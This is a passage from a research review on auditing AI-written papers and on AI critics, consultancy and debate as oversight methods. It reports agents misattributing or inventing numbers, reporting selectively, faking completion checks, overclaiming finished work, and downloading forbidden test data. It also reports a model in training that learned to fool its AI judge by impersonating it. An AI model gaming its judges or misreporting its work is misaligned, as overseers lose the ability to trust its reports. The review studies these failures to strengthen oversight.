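| Results typed into the program instead of computed | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and 11 of its own 15 papers passed. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed, as did four of Claude Opus 5.5's and none of the other six agents'.

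A number that contradicts the records may be invented or misattributed. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The team traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and 6 didn't appear at all. After adjusting for their sampling, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

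That estimate may be too high. The team also tested deliberately wrong numbers, made by slightly changing real ones, and 88% of them matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and an annotator would label it misattributed. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which looks like a coincidence.

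Other matches are much more convincing. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the old method's result as the new one's. So misattribution is clearly common, but the count doesn't establish that invention is rare. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented either, since an agent might have quoted them from an earlier paper or computed them without saving the results.

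There is no good estimate of how often agents report selectively. GPT-6 Astra found a failure on only 5% of the criteria that covered selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers removed the effect of selection beyond what the task's rules allowed.

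Agents can also be selective about reviews of their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. According to Research & Development World, a trade publication, the agents gave too much weight to their most lenient AI review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. For one paper, the agent's own review did not recommend acceptance in any of ten rounds of revision.

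All the counts from *Into the Unknown* depend on which model is the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 recheck 30 of the papers using the same criteria, and it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The team didn't establish which judge was more accurate.

### Tracing a number to its source

A simple search for a reported number in the agent's files is almost useless, because result files contain so many numbers. The researchers therefore built a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

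1. It takes a number from the paper, together with the words in its sentence or the labels in its table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value, and sets aside bulk data.
3. It scores how well the words around each entry match the words around the number in the paper.
4. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence.
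5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

The score in step 3 is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words around the entry. The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and the bottom stops long, general entries from scoring well against everything.

For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", a match that scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

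The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best matches for each number and asked it whether the number was traceable. The table covers the 211 hand-labelled numbers.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |

The checker accepts fewer unsupported numbers than Claude, mainly because it is stricter. Claude is better at telling traceable numbers from unsupported ones, with a score of about 2.0 on the sensitivity measure d′ compared with about 1.1 for the checker, although it relied on the checker to find the matches. All 19 unsupported numbers that Claude accepted were misattributed. The two methods work well together. Both accepted 52 of the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable.

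A number that the checker doesn't certify may still be correct. In the two samples, an estimated 57% and 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable, so an overseer who treated them all as false would usually be wrong.

### How an audit agent works

An audit agent checks methods and conclusions as well as numbers. ReAgent, which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built for papers written by AI, works roughly as follows:

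1. It extracts the paper's claims and records the method, dataset, settings, measure and reported result for each.
2. It finds the code and settings that correspond to each claim, and checks whether they do what the paper describes.
3. It plans how to test the claims that depend on an experiment, including which program to run and what output to expect.
4. It runs the experiment and saves the commands, logs and outputs. It may fix small problems such as a wrong file path, but it may not change the method.
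5. It compares the results with the claim and gives a verdict, with the evidence attached.

In simplified form, there are three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Case from ReAgent's tests |
|---|---|
| Matched | The paper reported a score of 99.42, and running the original evaluation again gave 99.42. |
| Mismatched | The paper credited an improvement to one statistical technique, but the code used another. |
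| Unverifiable | The paper reported 32.24 and the rerun gave 30.66, but a model file needed for the full experiment was actually a web page. |

ReAgent labelled the last case "Blocked" rather than a mismatch, because the missing file could explain the difference.

Step 1 has to start from the paper or the original plan, not from the agent's own list of what it ran. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its completion check on that schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never been scheduled. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 projects whose records they read.

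Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of 188 AI-generated projects as unverifiable, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. People found at least one inconsistency between the paper and the code in 28 of the remaining 96. The table shows how well three systems, all using GPT-5.4, picked out those 28 projects. Its counts are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| System | Inconsistent projects flagged (of 28) | Consistent projects flagged (of 68) |
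|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 | 47 |
| Static-Audit, adapted from earlier work | 28 | 66 |

Codex flagged about the same share of good projects as bad ones, so its verdicts were no better than guessing. Static-Audit flagged nearly everything, though its designers built it for a somewhat different task. ReAgent, using the same model, did much better, which suggests a structured procedure helps a lot, but about 4 in 10 of its warnings were still false alarms.

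The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 projects, but in 8 of those the code didn't match the paper, so running the experiments again wasn't enough to find the inconsistencies. ReAgent caught 7 of the 8 by reading the code.

### Keeping records that an auditor can use

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited XCIENTIST, a research system that links each idea to its sources, code and experiments. They call an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its support "claim drift". They checked whether cited sources supported the ideas, whether the code implemented them, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. The main problem they found was missing records.

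XCIENTIST's claim drift rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across these three checks on three research projects. But the formula is

rate = (mismatched + unverifiable) / all claims checked

so a claim counts towards "drift" even if the auditor simply couldn't find enough evidence to judge it. The individual counts are more informative:

| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems combined |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 362 | 344 |
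| Mismatched | 3 (0.8%) | 14 (4.1%) |
| Unverifiable | 26 (7.2%) | 172 (50%) |

XCIENTIST did better in this audit mostly because it kept better records. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra look for more evidence on the unverifiable claims. Of the other systems' 172 unverifiable claims, 113 turned out to be supported, 34 were mismatched and 25 remained unresolved. Of XCIENTIST's 26, 22 were supported, 1 was mismatched and 3 remained unresolved. Most of the unverifiable claims were sound, but a fair number were mismatches that the audit had missed because the other systems kept poorer records. The comparison isn't neutral, because XCIENTIST's developers ran it and each system made different claims.

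In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to records helps an auditor find overstated claims. They took 50 claims from their own system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the system's full records, and 0.268 when it had only the report. If at least half of the claims it flagged from the report alone had really been altered, as expected from guessing, it caught fewer than one in five of the altered claims.

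Records also have to be easy to search. Auditors did worse with the records of two other agents, even though those records usually contained the evidence. One altered report gave a coverage figure of 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and three of the six auditors missed the change because the main summary only pointed to another file with the true value. Another altered report left out a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data, and all three auditors who checked that report missed the omission.

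The same team gave eight people an hour each to find errors that it had planted in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the full records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

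The difference is large, but each group had only four people, and the study can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the extra records. Reports that didn't match a planted error may still have been right, since the paper may have had other faults.

An audit agent also found a real fault in DiscoveryAgent's work. It traced some saved predictions to a forbidden download of test data and identified the round of research when the download happened. The researchers went back to the previous round, blocked such downloads and reran the later work.

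### When the number is right but the conclusion is not

In most of these tests, the right answer was somewhere in the files. If a report gives 58.7% and the log gives 44.3%, an auditor only has to find the log entry. An overstated conclusion is harder to catch because every number in the report may be correct.

One of XCIENTIST's projects was a memory system that helps an AI model answer questions about long conversations. On a standard test, the new system's answers scored 0.391 for agreement with the reference answers, compared with 0.306 for an existing system, and it used 64% less text per question. The new system differed from the old one in several ways, and for some of its components there was no test of the system without that component. The same records would therefore support some claims and not others:

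| Possible claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The new system scored 0.391 and the old one 0.306." | The output files |
| "One particular component caused the improvement." | A comparison in which only that component changes |
| "The new system gives better answers in general." | Tests on other kinds of questions and conversations |

Wang and colleagues credited the gain only to the system as a whole. Suppose another report had credited it to a component that nobody had tested separately. An auditor could find the component in the code, rerun the system and reproduce the 0.391 result, but the claim would still be unwarranted. It assumes that the other changes didn't produce the gain, and nothing in the output files supports that assumption.

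To catch this, an auditor has to work out which comparison the conclusion needs and then check whether the agent ran it. XCIENTIST makes this easier by specifying the comparisons before the experiments begin. The auditor can then check the records for each one, but someone still has to judge whether they were the right comparisons. This judgment is harder to test than the ability to find an altered number. People reviewed 20 of XCIENTIST's audit verdicts and changed 6, partly because they found more evidence and partly because they interpreted a claim differently.

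## What these errors mean for oversight by AI critics

An audit agent checks a paper that another agent has already finished. Developers also use AI verdicts as rewards during training, which changes what the model writes next. A critic that regularly approves overstated claims could therefore teach a model to overstate.

### Critique, consultancy and debate

Suppose an AI system has analysed the nurses' survey and reports that coffee reduces headaches. An overseer has to decide whether to accept the report. Critique, consultancy and debate are three ways to help the overseer decide.

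In critique, a second model reads the report and the survey and lists any faults, and the overseer reads the list before deciding. The critic might object that the survey found only that coffee was associated with fewer headaches. Both the critic and the overseer have to judge support correctly. The critic has to notice that "reduces" goes too far, and the overseer has to see that the objection is sound.

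In consultancy, one model (the consultant) argues for an answer and the overseer decides whether to believe it, sometimes after asking questions. No other model argues against it, so the overseer has to spot any overstatement alone. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline. They often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, but in "open" consultancy it chooses which answer to argue for.

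Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. One might defend the claim about coffee while the other attacks it. Each gains by exposing gaps in the other's case, and the hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. The judge still has to decide whether a gap is real and whether it matters.

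William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in computer code, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). But the critics sometimes invented faults. An invented fault is itself an unsupported claim, so the overseer has to check critiques in the same way as the original report. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so oversight may not get easier as models improve.

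### The argument that critics breed overstatement

The worry about training can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Critics' verdicts decide which outputs earn a reward or win acceptance.
2. Critics miss some overstated claims.
3. Critics score confident wording higher than hedged wording.
4. Different critics make the same errors, so adding more critics doesn't cancel them.
5. A model in training shifts towards whatever the critics pass.

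Therefore, training against such critics makes a model overstate more.

The first premise holds for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdict is the reward. It matters less for tasks that a program can check, such as code with good tests. Overstatement is mostly a problem in reports and advice, where no such program exists.

Critics clearly do miss overstated claims, and most of the models tested give hedged texts lower scores. The evidence that they reward boosters such as "clearly" is weak, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a model can overstate a doubtful finding just by dropping the "may".

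Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Overstating must also bring a net benefit after counting the times the critic catches it.

### What one critic lets through

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are overstated. A critic flags 80% of the overstated claims and 15% of the warranted ones. These rates are invented, and the example assumes they are the same for every kind of claim.

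| | Overstated | Warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Passed | 20 | 765 | 785 |

This critic is useful as a filter because it cuts the share of overstated claims from 10% to about 2.5%. But only 80 of its 215 objections are right, and an overseer who finds that most are wrong may stop reading them.

Training favors whichever kind of claim gets more reward on average. Suppose a claim is rewarded only if the critic passes it. The critic passes 85% of warranted claims and 20% of overstated ones, so overstating gets more reward on average only if the reward for an overstated claim that passes is more than 4.25 times the reward for a warranted one. That seems unlikely, so this critic would discourage overstatement.

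However, real critics are much better at catching some kinds of overstatement than others. The judges that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested, most of them small models, noticed only 21% of deleted hedges. If our critic did no better, it would pass 79% of claims that had lost their "may". Deleting the hedge would then increase a model's average reward if the bolder claim earned just 8% more than the original. So a model in training could learn to avoid crude overstatement but still learn the subtle kind, and the critic's average hit rate would not reveal this.

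Developers can raise the hit rate by asking the critic explicit, narrow questions and giving it the underlying records, which helped audit agents a great deal.

 

### How a small preference compounds

In the October 2026 study of reworded papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. If a coin toss settled the ties, Sonnet would pick the confident version in 67% of pairs.

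Now suppose a developer has a large pool of answers, half worded confidently and half hedged. The developer draws random pairs, has the judge pick a winner from each, and fills the next pool with copies of the winners. If p is the share of confident answers and w is the judge's chance of picking the confident one from a mixed pair, the next share is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are confident, and the second covers mixed pairs. With w = 0.67, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 58.5%, 67% and 74% over three rounds, and passes 90% after six. GPT-5.5 had a weaker preference in the same study, equivalent to w = 0.56, which would raise the share to only 59% after three rounds.

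The calculation assumes that the two wordings carry the same content and that nothing else affects the choice. Real training moves in smaller steps and rewards other things too, so the predicted direction of the change is more believable than the predicted speed. Confident wording becomes overstatement only when it spreads to findings that needed their hedges.

Comparing answers in pairs can be riskier than scoring them one at a time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems, with an AI judge supplying the reward. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, because the judge chose partly on features other than correctness.

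A developer could weaken the preference at its source, with a correction like the one that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models.

### More critics, the same mistakes

If critics made their errors independently, a panel would soon outvote most of them. The usual way to measure how far a panel falls short of this is the effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with ρ = 0 count as ten, and ten with ρ = 1 count as one.

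*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had errors with a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they come from different companies, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

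Some of that overlap may come from a few wrong reference answers, since three good judges will all disagree with a wrong answer and appear to share a mistake. This matters more for accurate judges, because they make few other errors.

The same pattern appears in natural language inference, which is closer to judging whether evidence supports a claim. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 MultiNLI pairs that each had 100 human labels. The nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel got 72.0% right, while its best member got 71.8%.

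People disagreed about many of these pairs, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority reading. The most common error in the 51 cases was answering "contradiction" too readily, so shared errors can make a panel too harsh as well as too lenient.

Suppose a second critic with the same 80% hit rate also reviews the 1,000 claims, and the overseer acts if either critic objects. Together they would miss 4 of the 100 overstated claims if their errors were independent, and 20 if their errors were identical. At a correlation of 0.56, they would miss about 13, and false alarms would rise from 135 with one critic to about 185. The 0.56 comes from preference judgments, since nobody has measured the correlation for overstatement.

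A more varied panel helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed panel was the most accurate they tested on one of the two datasets. On the other, it got 91.5% right, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone got 93.3%, so the added independence didn't make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

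Letting the judges talk to one another can do harm. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built panels in which they told some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The varied panels also had varied personas, so the study doesn't show which kind of variety helped.

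### What models learn to get past a judge

The maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues give direct evidence that a model adapts to its judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

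Reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert text impersonating the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This shows that a model can learn to get wrong answers accepted. It doesn't directly show that a model learns to exaggerate findings, since a maths answer is either right or wrong. But if the task were writing a research report, authoritative language would be an obvious thing to learn.

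AI agents exaggerate how much work they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 models claimed to have completed a review in 48.4% of the runs in which they had not. OpenAI had earlier reported that another model, o3, made fewer false claims after it was given impossible tasks and rewarded for admitting failure. The 2026 paper attributes overclaiming to a pressure to appear finished that is present throughout a model's later training. That is plausible, but the cause can't be determined from the 48.4% figure alone.

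Training may also affect a model's confidence more generally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues, who argue that training a model to imitate examples tends to leave its confidence well calibrated, while training it to maximise a reward makes it overconfident.

### An opponent rewarded for objecting

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic to the training. One model sometimes wrote solutions and sometimes criticized them. If a solution received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic's reward rose as the judge's rating of the solution fell.

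The judge's verdicts now stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy no longer collapsed. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

This is the best reply to the argument that critics encourage overstatement, because the opponent keeps searching for whatever the model has learned to get past it. The opponent apparently has to keep learning, though, since fixed critics did no better than no critic in preliminary runs. An off-the-shelf critic may therefore not give the same protection.

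The critic also learned some bad habits. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the question. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error.

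Such a critic is also rewarded as much for getting a warranted claim rejected as for exposing an overstated one. If the judge is easily persuaded, the supervised model may learn to hedge everything instead of overstating, so a developer would need to measure both understatement and overstatement.

### When debate helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied debate without any training. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its solution unopposed.

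Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic took part. With gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate.

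Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. A single critique can therefore substitute for a full debate when the aim is only to get a verdict, and it takes less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, though.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. Each judge chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, one true and one false, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When they heard from a single consultant instead of reading a debate, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

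The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing and ten points below the consultancy group. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% for its final accuracy. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but it didn't clearly make the judges more accurate than guessing.

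The table shows results for six AI judges that were not told what to believe. Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found more favourable results for debate. When people judged claims about COVID-19, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so someone who always believed it would be right only about half the time. This partly explains the ten-point gap in final accuracy.

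### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies is probably due to differences in what the judges already knew. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. Their larger AI judges started at 85% or more and had probably seen the relevant facts in training, which their human judges mostly didn't know. In the COVID-19 study, the debaters could cite reference sources to give the judges evidence they lacked.

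The critic's ability also matters, because an opponent that is no better than the judge has little to offer. A very weak judge may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, which could explain Gemma's collapse. In the maths experiments, the opponent helped mainly by stopping the supervised model from learning to fool the judge, an effect that a test of single verdicts can't detect.

If this is right, debate should be most useful when a claim is overstated because it leaves out evidence. An opponent with the full records could tell the judge about the sick days that the nurses' report left out. Debate should help less when someone has deleted a "may", because the judge already has all the evidence and only has to notice that the wording is too strong.

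### Human overseers have biases too

Letting people make the final decision instead removes some of the errors that models share, but people make errors of their own.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants could question an AI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model's answers were right 75% of the time and their final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting the model's answers.

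Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were less inclined to follow the model, so they did better when it was wrong, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. The arguments seem to have made them more reluctant to trust the model rather than better at judging when it was right. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The models dated from 2023, but people would probably defer more to a more capable model.

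Rhetoric affects people as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (giving undue weight to early information). On average, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

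Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than these rewrites did, because the team kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate.

People are therefore not a neutral standard for measuring AI critics. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges imitating particular people's backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5% right after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. An overseer choosing between a person and a model has to compare their errors on the specific task.

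### Correct answers and proportionate claims

Nearly all of these experiments score whether the judge reached the correct answer. In the maths experiments, only the final answer counted, so a solution could earn full marks with faulty reasoning. In the study by Carro and colleagues, one of the two statements was simply true. Under these rules, a debater who defends "coffee reduces headaches" should win if coffee does reduce headaches, even if the debater's only evidence is a survey that can't show this.

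Researchers could test for overstatement by having the debaters argue about wording. One would defend "reduces", and the other would propose a weaker claim. But if the judge considers only which wording is better supported, the weaker claim will always have the advantage, and a claim as trivial as "some nurses drink coffee" would beat almost any other. The scoring would also have to reward a claim for how informative it is.

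Honest debaters can mislead a judge even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody has debated.

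Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate. In each of T rounds, a debater reports a probability, and the opponent can challenge it if it is too far off. The debater can shift every report by a small amount Δ to signal something unrelated to the question. Small shifts barely affect the chance of winning, but the information they convey grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit, so many small shifts can add up to a clear message. The theorem measures how much information the shifts convey, not whether the reader comes to believe something false.

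Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last W rounds. Averaging tends to cancel out random errors but not a steady slant. The smallest slant the opponent can expose shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, so checking four times as many rounds halves it but gives the judge more work. A similar check on a research report would test whether its departures from the evidence are all in the same direction.

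Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, suggest a way to accept a claim without trusting the model's argument. The overseer makes a series of small checks, each with a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim however the model responds. For example, to test the claim that a schedule meets all J of its requirements, a conference organiser can check requirements chosen at random. If at least one requirement fails, each check has at least a 1 in J chance of finding a failure. Enough passed checks bring the risk of accepting a false claim below any level the overseer chooses, but each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake.

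That trade-off is severe for a critic like the one in the first illustration. Suppose an overseer has it check randomly chosen claims from a long report and rejects the report at the first flag. If 10% of the claims are overstated, 13 checks are enough to reject the report at least 95% of the time. But because of false alarms, a report with no overstated claims would pass all 13 only 12% of the time. The overseer could count flags instead, expecting them on 15% of the claims in the sound report and 21.5% in the one with overstated claims. Distinguishing those two rates with a 5% risk of error each way would require checking about 380 claims, even if the critic's errors were independent from one claim to the next.
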